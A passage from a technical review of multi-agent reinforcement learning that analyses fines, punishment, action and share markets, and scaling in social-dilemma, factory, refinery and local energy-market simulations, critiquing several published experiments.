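If the partner always fines defection, any fine above 0.5 is enough. A fine of 2 works as long as the partner fines defection at least 25 percentage points more often than cooperation, while a fine of 0.6 requires a gap of 83 points. Small fines may have done so badly in the experiments because learners that are still exploring rarely distinguish defection from cooperation that reliably when they fine.

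The punisher, however, has no particular interest in cooperation. It collects $F$ whenever its partner makes the move it has chosen to fine. If the partner always cooperates, the punisher earns 2 per step by fining cooperation and nothing by fining defection. Once it fines cooperation, the partner does better to defect. Then the punisher does better to fine defection, and the partner goes back to cooperating.

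So mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium of the one-shot game, and with a fine above 0.5, neither is any other pair of fixed choices. In the only equilibrium, both agents choose randomly, each cooperating exactly half the time. If an agent cooperated more often, its partner would always fine cooperation, and if it cooperated less often, its partner would always fine defection. A larger fine doesn't change this. Each agent averages 0.5 per step, half of what mutual cooperation would give.

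Small changes to the rules lead to different incentives:

| Rule, with a fine above 0.5 | Best move to fine if the partner nearly always cooperates | Can mutual cooperation be an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| Agents can fine either move and keep the fine | Cooperation | No |
| Agents can fine only defection and keep the fine | Defection | Yes |
| Agents can fine either move, and nobody receives the fine | Makes no difference | Yes, but punishers have no reason to keep up the threat |
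| Agents can fine either move and pay a cost for each fine | Neither | Yes, but punishers drop the threat if partners sometimes defect by accident |

A rule that allowed fines only for defection would explain the experimental results easily. But Schmid and colleagues let agents fine either move and keep the fine, so their learners cooperated far more than the equilibrium predicts. The order in which the agents learned probably explains this:

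1. At first, agents choose at random and fine both moves equally often. The fines deter neither move, so agents earn more by defecting.
2. As agents defect more, they earn more by fining defection than by fining cooperation.
3. Once most agents fine defection, they earn more by cooperating.
4. Exploration fades before the agents discover that they could now profit from fining cooperation.

Schmid and colleagues similarly suggest that learning may have settled down only because exploration declined. When they modelled how populations of agents would switch between strategies, they found cycles instead of a stable equilibrium.

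Their description of the exploration rate can't be quite right, though. They report lowering it steadily from 1 to 0.0001 over all 4,000 steps. At step 500, agents would still have been choosing at random 87.5% of the time, so they could have cooperated at most 56% of the time. But the pairs had already reached full cooperation by then. Exploration had probably almost ended by that step, as it had in Schmid's Conflict game.

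A good test of this account would be to introduce fines to protect existing cooperation among agents. If the account is correct, the agents would learn to fine cooperation first, and those fines would destroy it.

### Groups of up to 128 agents

Schmid and colleagues then tested groups of 32, 64 and 128 Q-learners in a public goods game, a Prisoner's Dilemma for many players. Each contributor gives up 1 unit, and the environment doubles all contributions and divides the result equally among all agents. A contributor in a group of $N$ therefore gets back only $2/N$ from its own contribution. Without fines, cooperation stayed low and unstable. With fines, more than 90% of agents cooperated at all three group sizes, and larger fines produced more cooperation.

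The published rewards don't match these rules. If everyone contributes, the total should equal the number of agents, but the plotted totals reach roughly 1,000 for 32 agents and 16,000 for 128. They would fit if all rewards in the experiment were $N$ times as large as the formula gives. This would also make sense of the fines, which otherwise seem absurdly large:

| Agents | Fines tested | Loss from contributing, by the formula | The same loss times the number of agents |
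|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 20, 40, 70 | 0.94 | 30 |
| 64 | 50, 100, 160 | 0.97 | 62 |
| 128 | 60, 150, 300 | 0.98 | 126 |

In each row, the smallest fine is below the loss in the last column and the other two are above it.

Schmid and colleagues also set the fine at 160 and counted which actions the 64 agents chose, averaging over 25 runs. Early on, agents mostly defected and fined defection. Later, about 50 cooperated and fined defection, about 10 cooperated and fined cooperation, and about 4 defected and fined cooperation.

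With random pairs, these numbers imply about 13 fines per step for cooperation and about 3 for defection, so most fines were for cooperating. Cooperation still survived because if an agent had switched to defection, its partner would have fined it nearly four times out of five.

The 50 agents that fined defection also gave up a lot of reward. At these rates, an agent collects about 10 per step by fining defection and about 150 by fining cooperation. If they had kept exploring, they would probably have found the larger reward, so the high rate of cooperation may be temporary.

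In another test, only some of 16 agents could impose fines. Late in training, these agents earned more than the others, regardless of how many were in each group. Schmid and colleagues conclude that it is rational for each agent to use fines. But the agents without this power had to pay fines and could never collect any, so the test mainly shows that the power to fine others is valuable.

The method has also done badly in more complicated games. *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (Tang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) retested it in four grid games with two to twelve agents and five runs per game. In three of the games, agents using the method earned less than ordinary independent learners. The paper found that agents pursued the rewards for punishing and neglected the task. An agent that can fine any move profits by guessing another agent's next move, even if that move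 is harmless.

### What does a threat cost?

Agents can misuse fines, but fines cost much less than payments. Suppose 100 agents play a public goods game in which a contribution costs 1 and returns 5, split equally among all agents. The contributor gets back 0.05 and so loses 0.95, while the group as a whole gains 4.

To persuade the other 99 agents to contribute, one agent would have to pay each of them at least 0.95 per step, or about 94 in total. In return, it would get 99 × 0.05, which is less than 5. If it could instead threaten each of them with a fine of 1, and they all contributed, it would get the same benefit without paying anything.

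A contract could split the bill equally among all 100 agents, so that each received about as much as it paid, but only if everyone signed.

*Carrots vs. Sticks* (Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest, 2017) explains why penalties can cost an enforcer less than rewards. A reward and a penalty of the same size give a risk-neutral agent the same incentive, but the enforcer pays rewards to agents who comply and imposes penalties on those who don't. If each reward or penalty costs the enforcer the same amount, penalties cost less in total when more than half of the agents comply, and at 90% compliance rewards cost nine times as much as penalties.

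An enforcer can also reuse a threat that it didn't have to carry out, whereas it has to pay a new reward every time. *Carrots, sticks, and the multiplication effect* (Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest, 2010) calls this the multiplication effect. In the example with 100 agents, an enforcer that can fine only one agent per step could number the other 99 and announce that it will fine the first one on the list that doesn't contribute. Agent 1 then contributes, because otherwise it would certainly be fined. Agent 2 can work this out and expects to be next in line, so it contributes too, and so on down the list until the threat of one fine has influenced all 99.

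This example assumes agents that reason perfectly, but learning agents sometimes defect by accident while exploring. If each of the 99 did so 5% of the time, the enforcer would have to impose about five fines per step. At a cost of 1 per fine, it would spend more on fines than it gained from the contributions.

The enforcer's mistakes weaken its fines. If it misjudges one action in ten, whether the agent complied or not, a fine of 1 deters only as much as an error-free fine of 0.8, because some defectors escape and some contributors pay. (Errors weaken rewards to the same extent.) At this error rate, the enforcer in the example would need a fine of about 1.2, and would wrongly fine about ten contributors per step even if everyone contributed. An enforcer that keeps the fines would also profit from these mistakes.

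Payments are better suited to tasks that only a few agents should do. If one cleaner is enough for the river in Cleanup, paying that agent is simpler than threatening all the others with penalties for not cleaning. Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest make a similar point about rescuing a drowning person, where only one bystander should jump into the water.

Agents can also use fines to extort work that isn't worth doing. Suppose a job raises agent 1's reward by 1 but lowers agent 2's by 2. Agent 1 would never pay agent 2 enough to do it. But if agent 1 could impose a fine of 3, it could force agent 2 to do the job, and their total reward would fall by 1. *Carrots versus sticks* (De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci, 2009) warns that penalties are inherently more dangerous than rewards if the enforcer isn't benevolent.

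### Who pays for punishment?

Punishers in Schmid's design earn money, but punishing usually lowers the punisher's own payoff. In the game with 100 agents, an agent that makes one defector contribute gains only 0.05 per step. If punishing lowers its payoff by 1, the defector has to keep contributing for 20 steps before the punisher breaks even, while the other agents benefit without punishing anyone. Each agent would therefore prefer to leave punishment to someone else.

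*Probabilistic sharing solves the problem of costly punishment* (2014) describes the means of punishment as another public good, open to the same free-riding as a forest or a pasture. Researchers call this the second-order free-rider problem. The paper adds that punishment is likely to fail when it costs more than the fines it imposes, even if every cooperator is willing to pay for it.

Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023), in *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, tested whether learners would give up reward to punish others. Five deep Q-learners played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in pairs and could punish each other after each round. Punishing reduced the punisher's reward by 10 and the target's by 3, but the environment gave the punisher a bounty of 7 or 12 if the target had defected.

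| | Change in punisher's reward | Change in target's reward | Change in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punishing a cooperator | −10 | −3 | −13 |
| Punishing a defector, bounty of 7 | −3 | −3 | −6 |
| Punishing a defector, bounty of 12 | +2 | −3 | −1 |

With the bounty of 7, the agents never learned to punish, and cooperation failed in every setting, even when punishing defectors improved an agent's public reputation and agents could use reputations to choose their partners. With the bounty of 12, all groups learned to cooperate. The experiment shows that learners punish when they profit from it, but the profit came from an environment that already had information on which agents had defected.

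The cost of punishment can also have sudden effects. The reinforcement learners in *Emergence of cooperation under punishment* (2024) cooperated about 47% of the time without punishment. When the cost of punishing was low, they cooperated more as punishment became harsher. When punishment was harsh, a rise in its cost could make cooperation collapse abruptly. Over a range of costs, either high cooperation or almost complete defection could persist, depending on the agents' earlier behavior.

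### Punishing the wrong agents

People sometimes punish cooperators too. *Second-order freeriding on antisocial punishment restores the effectiveness of prosocial punishment* (2017) cites a 2008 study in *Science* that examined this behaviour across societies. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), some language-model agents also tended to punish larger contributors more, and the option to punish lowered contributions, whereas it raises them among people.

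Random exploration can be enough to make reinforcement learners punish cooperators. The agents in Dasgupta and Musolesi's experiment punished many cooperators at first, although they lost 10 each time and earned no bounty. They began to target defectors more accurately only after about 140 episodes, and cooperation rose sharply at around episode 350. Until then, agents had little reason to cooperate, because they might be punished whether they cooperated or defected.

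Dasgupta and Musolesi also let uninvolved agents judge each pair. This produced more cooperation sooner, but the judges never completely stopped punishing cooperators. Dasgupta and Musolesi suspect that defection disappeared before the judges had seen enough of it to learn whom to punish. Groups in which players punished only their own partners cooperated somewhat less but earned more reward because they punished much less.

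### Learning what the group punishes

Agents may aim their punishments better if they learn from everyone's punishments. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) made every punishment public but kept the agents' rewards and policies private. Their agents punish each other with a beam. One hit freezes the target for 25 steps, and a second hit soon afterwards removes it for 25 steps and deducts 10 from its reward.

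Each agent trains a neural network classifier to predict whether the group would punish another agent's recent behavior. The agent gets extra reward for punishing when the classifier predicts punishment and loses reward for punishing when it doesn't. Vinitsky and colleagues mostly set the loss at twice the gain.

In one of their games, agents plant and eat berries of three colours. A colour grows faster the more of the field it covers, so everyone benefits if the group agrees on one colour, but planting takes time away from eating. Half the agents prefer red berries and half prefer green. Agents with the classifier agreed on a colour more often than ordinary learners and earned more, even after subtracting losses from punishment. They also did better in a version of Cleanup where they had to agree on which of two kinds of pollution to remove.

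The agents punished at least as much as before, so the improvement must have come from punishing different behaviour. But the behaviour they enforced wasn't always the best available. Some groups settled on blue berries, which no agent preferred, because the classifier had reinforced chance patterns from early in training.

Vinitsky and colleagues also had to stop the classifier from learning after 50 million steps. When they let it continue, returns rose sharply and then fell. This may be because agents kept hitting cooperators at random while exploring and the classifier learned to recommend this, or because the classifier lost its ability to recognise free-riding once free-riding had become rare.

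Public punishments are easier to share than private rewards, which agents with different owners may not want to reveal. But the agents punish only because their designer added a reward for it. An owner could leave out this reward and still benefit when other agents punish free-riders.

The extra reward can also become a goal in itself. In the two-agent Coin Game, Tang and colleagues tested a similar method that rewards agents for enforcing the group's norms. Both agents ended up punishing every action and never learned to collect coins.

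### Punishing in proportion to the harm

Tang and colleagues' own method gives punishers no reward. Each agent first trains a network to predict which of another agent's actions would most reduce its own reward. It treats an action as defection if the network gives that action a higher probability than a random guess would, and it punishes more harmful actions more severely. Punishing also lowers the punisher's reward, in most of the tests by as much as it lowers the target's. If punishing a target repeatedly fails to reduce defection, the agent punishes that target less often.

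In a public goods game with five agents, each contribution of 1 returns 3, split equally among all five, so a contributor gets back 0.6 and loses 0.4. If the four others each fine a defector $\delta$, an agent does better by contributing when $4\delta > 0.4$, or $\delta > 0.1$. In the simulations, agents cooperated fully with fines of 0.3 or more, even when each fine cost the punisher up to 1.4. With fines of 0.2, they did so only when each fine cost the punisher 0.4 or less.

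The method also earned the highest total reward in all four grid games. To find out why, Tang and colleagues replaced the trained network with a random one, and in a separate test kept agents from reducing unsuccessful punishment:

| Total reward | Full method | Random choice of what to punish | No reduction of unsuccessful punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin Game | 24.6 | 0.01 | 24.6 |
| Clearing snow, four agents | 119.6 | 31.8 | 119.5 |
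| Stag hunt on a grid, four agents | 19.0 | 0.01 | 19.0 |
| Foraging, twelve agents | 439.3 | 60.6 | 438.8 |

Nearly all the benefit came from recognising harmful actions. Reducing unsuccessful punishment made almost no difference when all agents used the method, because they soon stopped defecting. It saved money only against opponents that kept defecting whatever happened.

Tang and colleagues' proof that their agents cooperate doesn't depend on how much reward an agent loses by punishing. The method decides when an agent punishes, so the agent loses the same amount whether or not it contributes. For the same reason, no agent in these experiments could avoid that loss by leaving punishment to others.

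## What happens as the number of agents grows?

Schmid tested fines with up to 128 agents, but the environment gave each agent one random partner per step. An agent therefore had the same six choices in a group of 128 as in a pair. Most markets let agents choose their trading partners, so each new agent adds to the choices every other agent must learn about.

### How many choices does each agent have?

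Suppose there are $N$ agents, and each has $A$ basic actions, such as four directions to move in. In an action market without limits, an agent picks its own action and then decides separately about each of the others. It can offer to buy one of that agent's $A$ actions or make no offer. This gives it

$$A\,(A+1)^{N-1}$$

choices. With four basic actions, that is 20 choices for two agents, 100 for three and about $1.2 \times 10^{11}$ for sixteen. (The formula in Schmid's thesis has $N$ in the exponent, but the examples beside it correctly use $N-1$.)

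The number of possible actions grows a little more slowly in an unrestricted shareholder market. An agent decides whether to buy from and whether to sell to each other agent, which makes four possibilities per partner.

A learner can't try billions of options, so Schmid and colleagues restrict the offers. The table compares the rules when each agent has four basic actions.

| Rule | Choices per agent | 4 agents | 8 agents | 16 agents |
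|---|---|---|---|---|
| No market | $A$ | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Action market, separate offer to everyone | $A(A+1)^{N-1}$ | 500 | 312,500 | 120 billion |
| Shareholder market, separate decision about everyone | $A \cdot 4^{N-1}$ | 256 | 65,536 | 4.3 billion |
| Action market, one offer per step | $A + A^2(N-1)$ | 52 | 116 | 244 |
| Shareholder market, sales open to all | $2AN$ | 32 | 64 | 128 |
| DEAL contracts | $A(N+1)$ | 20 | 36 | 68 |
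| Action market with one random partner | $A(A+1)$ | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The count of $2AN$ choices for open share sales doesn't quite match the rule that Schmid and colleagues describe. They say an agent can make either one offer to buy or one offer to sell at each step, which would give $A(N+1)$ choices, as in DEAL. Their formula also includes buying and selling at the same step.

These are the choices open to one agent. The joint action space, which contains every combination of all the agents' choices, still grows exponentially with the number of agents. Sixteen agents with four actions each have about 4.3 billion combinations even without a market, and about $10^{38}$ with one offer per step.

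A central learner that stored a value for every combination of state and agents' choices would need $|S|k^N$ entries for $|S|$ states, $N$ agents and $k$ choices per agent (*Mean Field Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). Neural networks need less memory but may still require a lot of data to learn coordinated behaviour. Independent learners evaluate only their own choices, so the restrictions help them directly. But the reward for each choice still depends on what the other agents do, and agents encounter only a tiny fraction of the combinations during training.

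### What do the restrictions rule out?

If an agent can make only one offer per step, it can't pay several rivals to step back from a machine at the same time. It also takes longer to discover which offer is useful as the group grows. When an agent with four basic actions chooses at random, it makes a particular offer to a particular partner on average once in 13 steps in a group of four, and once in 61 in a group of sixteen.

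When all the agents choose at random, sellers are paid about as often in a large group as in a small one. A seller receives about 0.23 payments per step in a group of four and 0.25 in a group of sixteen. Each potential buyer is less likely to choose a given seller in the larger group, but there are more buyers. So the main difficulty in a larger group is that buyers have more offers to try.

When any agent can buy shares, a seller can't choose its shareholders. This works well in a factory where every rival could get in the way, but it would work less well in Cleanup. An apple picker there might want to give shares only to the agent near the river, but other pickers could also claim them, and each additional shareholder would reduce what the picker keeps.

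In DEAL, each offer names one agent, but an agent that accepts must accept every offer it has received. Schmid reasons that the agent has no reason to distinguish between the contracts because each requires the same behavior and pays the same compensation. It does have a reason if some partners are less likely than others to pay before the episode ends.

Contracts in the larger DEAL tests lasted only one step, so an agent could get only one rival at a time to give way. An agent also couldn't offer one contract while accepting another, because it would have had to take its best and worst actions at once. Agents therefore couldn't form chains in which one gives way to a more urgent rival while paying a less urgent one to give way to it.

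The designer can also limit what is for sale. With a single product, such as a step back in the Coin Game, and one offer per step, each of sixteen agents would have only 64 choices. Schmid also suggests bundles, where the buyer pays for any one of several actions. Both ideas require the designer to know which actions are worth buying.

Pairing agents at random keeps the number of choices constant, but an agent can't seek out the partner that matters. If only one of sixteen agents is near the river, each of the others meets it once in fifteen steps on average. In the public goods game with fines, this mattered less because every agent's contribution affected everyone equally.

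### Can agents avoid the long list of choices?

Instead of limiting the offers, a designer can use a factored policy, in which one part of the network chooses the agent's own action and other parts choose the offers. With sixteen agents and four basic actions, this requires 4 outputs for the agent's own action and 5 for each of the 15 possible partners, or 79 in total. A network with a separate output for each combination would need 120 billion outputs.

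Kölle, Rietdorf and Schmid's split scheduling agents worked in a similar way and did well, although that experiment included only four agents.

The disadvantage is that separate decisions may be inconsistent. Paying a rival to leave a coin is useful only if the buyer then collects it. If the part that makes offers has no information about the agent's next move, the agent may pay for a coin it doesn't collect. Choosing the move first and passing it to the part that makes offers would solve this.

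Agents could also trade only with their neighbours. With three possible partners and one offer per step, an agent has 52 choices, however large the group is. Schmid suggests this for future work, since agents often compete only for nearby resources. He also imagines resources that set their own prices and accept offers only from nearby agents.

But agents that affect each other aren't always close together. In Cleanup, the agents that eat the apples are far from the agent that cleans the river, so a limit based on distance would prevent the most useful trade. The designer would need to define neighbours by who affects whom. *Mean Field Reinforcement Learning* notes that methods based on sparse networks of interaction can keep track of individual agents and allow for differences between them.

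Mean-field methods ignore which agent takes which action. *Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning without Synchrony* (2026) describes an approximation from 2018 in which an agent responds to the average action of its neighbours instead of to each neighbour's action. This assumes that the agents are interchangeable, so only the number of agents taking each action matters. Sixteen agents with four actions each can produce 4.3 billion combinations of actions but only 969 different sets of counts.

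The saving is smaller when each agent has many choices. With 20 choices each, sixteen agents can produce about 4 billion different sets of counts. *Learning Approximate Nash Equilibria in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Mean-Field Subsampling* (2026) gives the general rule for $n$ interchangeable agents. The search space no longer grows exponentially with $n$ but in proportion to

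$$n^{|S_l||A_l|}$$

where $|S_l|$ and $|A_l|$ are the numbers of states and actions that one agent can have. Market actions increase $|A_l|$ and therefore the exponent. *Towards Scaling Reinforcement Learning to Massive Populations* (2026) similarly warns that describing the whole population becomes too expensive when there are many states and actions. The description can sometimes be shortened. In the paper's routing game, 56 numbers are enough, one for each link in the network.

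Mean-field methods also fit poorly with offers to named partners, because an average doesn't show who made an offer to whom. They would fit open offers better, such as a promise to pay anyone who steps back. An agent would then have 20 choices in a group of any size, but it might have to pay everyone. At Schmid's Coin Game price of 1.25, paying fifteen sellers would cost it 18.75 in a single step.

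Sharing policies can greatly reduce the computation needed for training. *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (2026) reports a method that trains one policy per type of agent. Training two policies, one for each type of building, took 26.7 minutes on a 16-core processor, and the same policies then controlled groups of 7 to 1,000 agents. Their running time grew in proportion to the number of agents. According to the paper, methods with centralised training usually stop at a few dozen agents.

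One designer supplies all the policies in that system, which isn't a market. It also assumes separable dynamics, meaning that one agent's actions don't change another's state. In a social dilemma, agents constantly interfere with each other, and their owners may not want to use a common policy. The result shows that 1,000 learning agents are computationally feasible under these conditions. It doesn't show that self-interested agents would find good trades at that scale.

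### Markets in a factory and a refinery

Schmid and colleagues compared the action market and the shareholder market with 4, 8 and 16 agents in two simulated workplaces.

The **Smartfactory** is a version of the factory from the DEAL tests. An agent earns its reward only after visiting every machine that its job requires, and each machine is unavailable for eight steps after use. An urgent job is worth 5 and any other job is worth 1. Episodes are too short for every agent to finish, so the total reward is higher when the others let an agent with an urgent job go first.

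The **Refinery** has two kinds of agent, refiners and consumers, that depend on the same raw material. A refiner can consume a unit for a reward of 0.02 or refine it, but it cannot consume a unit it has refined. A consumer can use only refined units and gets a reward of 5 for each. Without a market, refiners do best by consuming the raw material, although refining it would create 250 times as much reward.

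Trade should be easy here, since any price between 0.02 and 5 benefits both sides. Tiny shares could also work, because a refiner that holds more than 0.4% of a consumer's reward gains by refining a unit for it. However, the published rules don't reserve a refined unit for the agent that paid for it, so another consumer might get the reward.

The researchers trained deep Q-networks (DQN) and PPO agents without a market and with each of the two markets. They also included MADDPG, which is trained centrally. Schmid's thesis reports 30 runs per setting, and the earlier paper reports 20.

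| Learner and market | Total reward | Effect of adding agents |
|---|---|---|
| DQN with shares | Close to the best possible | Remained close to the best possible |
| PPO with shares | Close to the best possible | Needed more training |
| DQN with action market | Lower than with shares in the four-agent Smartfactory | Became more stable in the Smartfactory and almost matched shares with 16 agents |
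| PPO with action market | No better than without a market | Became worse |
| DQN or PPO without a market | Low to middling | Remained low to middling |
| MADDPG | Lowest, and declined during training | Did poorly at every size |

DQN with shares learned fastest and most reliably in nearly every setting. The exception was the four-agent Refinery, where PPO with shares reached the best possible total by the end of training. (One sentence in the thesis says that PPO gained nothing from shares in the Smartfactory, but the rest of the discussion attributes this failure to the action market.)

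Schmid and colleagues suspect that PPO struggled with the action market because the market gave each agent more choices, but that can't be the whole explanation. With sixteen agents, PPO coped with the 128 choices of the shareholder market, yet it gained nothing from the action market even when four agents had only 52 choices each.

How the two algorithms use experience may also matter. DQN stores past steps and learns from them repeatedly, so it can make more use of a rare successful trade. PPO learned from each batch of 5,000 steps four times and then discarded it. Another possible cause is that buyers in the action market can save money by not paying. Testing PPO in an action market with only one product would help to separate these explanations, because sixteen agents would then have just 64 choices each.

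The comparison is stronger evidence that markets can help independent learners than that markets beat other methods. The researchers adjusted the settings for DQN and PPO by hand until performance seemed good enough, then used the same settings with and without markets. They chose MADDPG's settings in a scenario with at most two agents and used the same settings with sixteen. MADDPG's falling reward suggests that it was badly tuned, so its low score is weak evidence about centralised training in general. A fairer test would tune every method separately at each group size and include agents that share all rewards equally.

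Schmid expects larger experiments to work too, because he saw no loss of efficiency with up to sixteen agents. The best combinations showed no loss, but PPO with an action market got worse. With 100 agents, each would have 1,588 choices in the action market and 800 in the shareholder market, far more than in any of these tests.

### How do prices affect who gets the reward?

Schmid and colleagues also varied the price and the dividend in the Smartfactory with eight DQN agents, and compared how much agents with urgent jobs received with how much the others received. At every level tested, agents with a market came closer to the best possible total than agents without one.

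Higher prices and dividends moved reward from agents with urgent jobs to those with less urgent ones, as we would expect if urgent agents pay the others to make way. The effect was much stronger with shares than in the action market. Higher dividends also lowered the total reward, while the price in the action market affected it less.

Open share sales may explain the difference. Schmid and colleagues tested dividends up to about 1. If seven rivals each hold a share that pays 1, an agent with an urgent job owes them 7 for a job worth 5, so it has no reason to finish. If the dividend is instead a fraction of the reward, seven shares of 20% each add up to 140% of it. A dividend that works among four agents can therefore be too high among eight. In the action market, by contrast, buyers make only one offer per step and can stop when further purchases aren't worthwhile.

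However, the efficiency measure may make all the results look closer to the best possible total than they are. Schmid gives that total as 5, the value of one urgent job, but each of the other jobs is worth 1. If even one of those could also be finished, the best total would be higher.

He found that under DEAL, the less urgent agents' combined share of the reward also grew with the size of the group, and he took this as a sign of an effective market. But each episode in that test had exactly one urgent job, so every added agent was a less urgent one, and their combined share could have grown without any trade. The reward per agent and the payments it received would show how much came from contracts.

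### What if no single buyer will pay?

Suppose an action costs one agent 3 and gives each of ten others a benefit of 1. The group gains 7, but no single buyer would pay more than 1. The seller needs at least 3, so no two agents can agree on a price.

But several buyers can pay for the same action. If the price is 0.4, eight buyers together pay 3.2 and the seller gains 0.2. Each of the eight keeps 0.6 of its benefit. The other two pay nothing and keep the full 1, so each buyer would rather be one of those two. If nine buyers offer to pay, any one of them can withdraw without losing the benefit. If only seven offer, the seller would receive 2.8, so it does better to refuse.

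This reasoning assumes that the seller sees the offers before it acts. In the ordinary action market it doesn't, so even a buyer whose payment is necessary has an incentive to withhold it.

A group agreement can deal with both problems. The ten buyers could sign a contract to pay 0.5 each if the seller performs the action. The seller would gain 2 and each buyer 0.5. If the contract takes effect only when all ten sign, no buyer can benefit without paying.

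A contract that every buyer must sign is more likely to fail as the group grows. Suppose every buyer wants the contract but votes at random 10% of the time because it is still exploring. Each then rejects it 5% of the time. Ten buyers would all accept about 60% of the time, but a hundred would all accept only 0.6%. Each buyer can also threaten to reject the contract unless it gets a larger share of the gain.

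With the same random votes and a price of 0.4, a contract that needs only eight of the ten signatures would succeed about 99% of the time. But if only signers have to pay, buyers again have a reason to let others sign instead. If everyone has to pay once eight have signed, the contract works like a tax on the other two.

A group contract doesn't have to become more complicated as the group grows. *Fair Contracts in Principal-Agent Games with Heterogeneous Types* (2025) studies a principal (an agent that offers contracts to others) that offers every agent the same simple linear contract, with the aim of making outcomes fairer without reducing total welfare. A linear contract typically pays an agent a fixed fraction of what it produces, so the principal needs to choose only one number. Using the same contract for everyone avoids a separate negotiation with each agent, but someone still has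 to fund the payments.

### Which groups should form, and how should they divide the gain?

If agents can choose their groups freely, the number of possible agreements grows exponentially with the number of agents. Sixteen agents can form 120 pairs but 65,519 groups of two or more. Cooperative game theory studies which of these groups would be stable and how their members might divide what they earn.

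One standard answer is the core, the set of divisions in which no group of agents could do better by leaving and making its own agreement. In the example with ten buyers, a division is in the core if the payments add up to at least 3 and each buyer pays between 0 and 1. The core includes the division in which three buyers pay 1 each and the other seven pay nothing, so a stable division can still be unfair.

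The Shapley value gives a single answer. It imagines the agents joining one by one in every possible order and pays each the average amount it adds. The seller can create a gain only together with more than three buyers, and the gain is then the number of buyers minus 3. In a random order, the seller is equally likely to join after any number of buyers from 0 to 10, so its value is

$$\frac{1+2+3+4+5+6+7}{11} \approx 2.55$$

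Each buyer gets about 0.45 of the remaining gain, which means paying the seller about 0.55.

This calculation is short because the buyers are identical. In general, the calculation requires the value of every possible group, and eleven agents can form 2,047 groups. Schmid argues that learning agents can't know these values before the groups form, and that a group's value may depend on how long the group lasts. He therefore allows contracts only between pairs. This keeps learning manageable, but it leaves out agreements like the one with ten buyers.

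### When a deal harms someone else

A deal between two agents can make both better off and still reduce the total reward if it harms a third.

Suppose agent 1 pays agent 2 0.5 to wait in a doorway. Agent 1 gains 1 because its route stays clear, agent 2 loses 0.3 by waiting, and agent 3 loses 2 because it can't get through. After the payment, agent 1 is better off by 0.5 and agent 2 by 0.2, but the total across all three agents has fallen by 1.3.

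DEAL alone could harm a third agent, because the accepting agent's move may clear the way for the paying agent but block someone else, who receives no compensation. Trade can also help agents collude. Schmid gives the example of price-fixing cartels, whose members benefit from cooperating at the expense of outsiders.

As the number of agents grows, a deal between two of them can harm more bystanders. If a deal raises the two partners' combined reward by 1 and lowers every other agent's by 0.1, it increases the total reward of a group of four, where the two bystanders lose 0.2 between them. The same deal leaves the total unchanged in a group of twelve and reduces it in any larger group.

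A single victim could sometimes prevent the harm by making a better offer. In the doorway example, Agent 3 loses 2 while the other two gain only 0.7 between them, so Agent 3 could pay them both to abandon the deal. But if that loss were split evenly among twenty agents, each would lose only 0.1, and none would pay enough alone to stop the deal.

A contract that needs everyone's consent would protect bystanders, because they could reject any deal that left them worse off than they would be with no contract. But one agent could also block a deal that harms nobody. Smaller agreements would be easier to reach if only the agents they affect had to consent, but someone would first have to work out who those agents are.

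The factory experiments can't show how often trades harmed other agents. They report the total reward and break it down by whether agents had urgent or less urgent jobs, so gains by the rest of a group can hide one agent's loss. To detect this harm, researchers would have to replay the same situation with and without a given trade and compare every agent's reward.

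## Do the results carry over to energy markets and language-model agents?

Local energy markets and agents built on language models are closer to practical use than grid worlds with apples and a dirty river. In energy markets, participants already pay each other in money. Language-model agents can negotiate in ordinary language, but they bring habits from earlier training and usually don't learn from their earnings.

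### How agents bid for electricity

In a local energy market, buildings with solar panels and batteries can trade electricity with each other as well as with the grid company. Salazar-Peña, Tabares and González-Mancera (2026), in *MARLEM*, built a simulator for such markets. In each trading period, an agent submits a bid with four parts: a price, a quantity, whether it wants to buy or sell, and a preferred trading partner. The simulator reduces any quantity that the agent couldn't physically supply or store, then matches the bids in three rounds:

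1. Agents that named each other as preferred partners trade first.
2. The remaining bids go into an auction that matches the highest-paying buyers with the cheapest sellers. Ties go to the agent with the better reputation, a score based on past reliability, fair pricing and help to the grid.
3. The grid company buys or sells whatever is left, at worse prices than agents can offer each other.

Suppose the grid company buys at 100 and sells at 300. One agent offers to buy at 220, and another offers to sell at 180. Under one of the simulator's pricing rules, they trade at the midpoint of 200, so the buyer pays 100 less per unit than it would with the grid company, and the seller earns 100 more.

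Price and quantity can take any value within limits, so an agent's network outputs numbers directly instead of scoring a long list of possible offers. This works better for choosing a price than for choosing a partner, because a price of 201 is nearly the same as 200, while partner 4 may have nothing in common with partner 3.

### What does "implicit cooperation" mean?

Salazar-Peña and colleagues want agents to keep supply and demand in balance without sending each other messages. They call this implicit cooperation. Every agent sees the same indicators of how the whole system is doing, such as how congested the power lines are and how far supply is from demand. The indicators also affect each agent's reward:

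$$R_i = R_{\text{base},i}\,(1 + f_{\text{coop}}\, f_{\text{contrib},i}) - \text{penalties}$$

The base reward comes mainly from the agent's trading profit. The factor $f_{\text{coop}}$ is higher when the system is doing well, and $f_{\text{contrib},i}$ measures how much agent $i$ contributed. Agents are penalized for trading with the grid company and for leaving demand unmet.

With a base reward of 10 and factors of 0.5 and 0.4, the agent gets 12 before penalties. But if the base reward is −10, the same factors give −12, so helping the grid lowers the reward of an agent that is losing money.

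The payments for electricity are true transfers, but the cooperation bonus is newly created reward, like an unrestricted planner's subsidies. Household electricity bills include no such bonus, so someone would have to fund it before owners had a reason to train their agents to earn it.

### What happened when agents learned to trade energy?

The results in *MARLEM* come from seven agents that bid at random. Adding well-placed batteries raised their average reward from about −61,600 to +42,900, which shows the effect of the batteries but not of learning.

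Salazar-Peña, Tabares and González-Mancera (2026), in *Harnessing Implicit Cooperation*, then trained eight agents, including a hospital, a shopping mall and a solar farm, on a model of a 34-node electricity network. They combined three learning algorithms with three ways of training and ran each of the nine set-ups for 10,000 simulated days. The table compares the best algorithm for each way of training.

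| | One central controller | Central training, local decisions | Independent learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 3,144 | 3,158 | 2,998 |
| Share of energy traded locally | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
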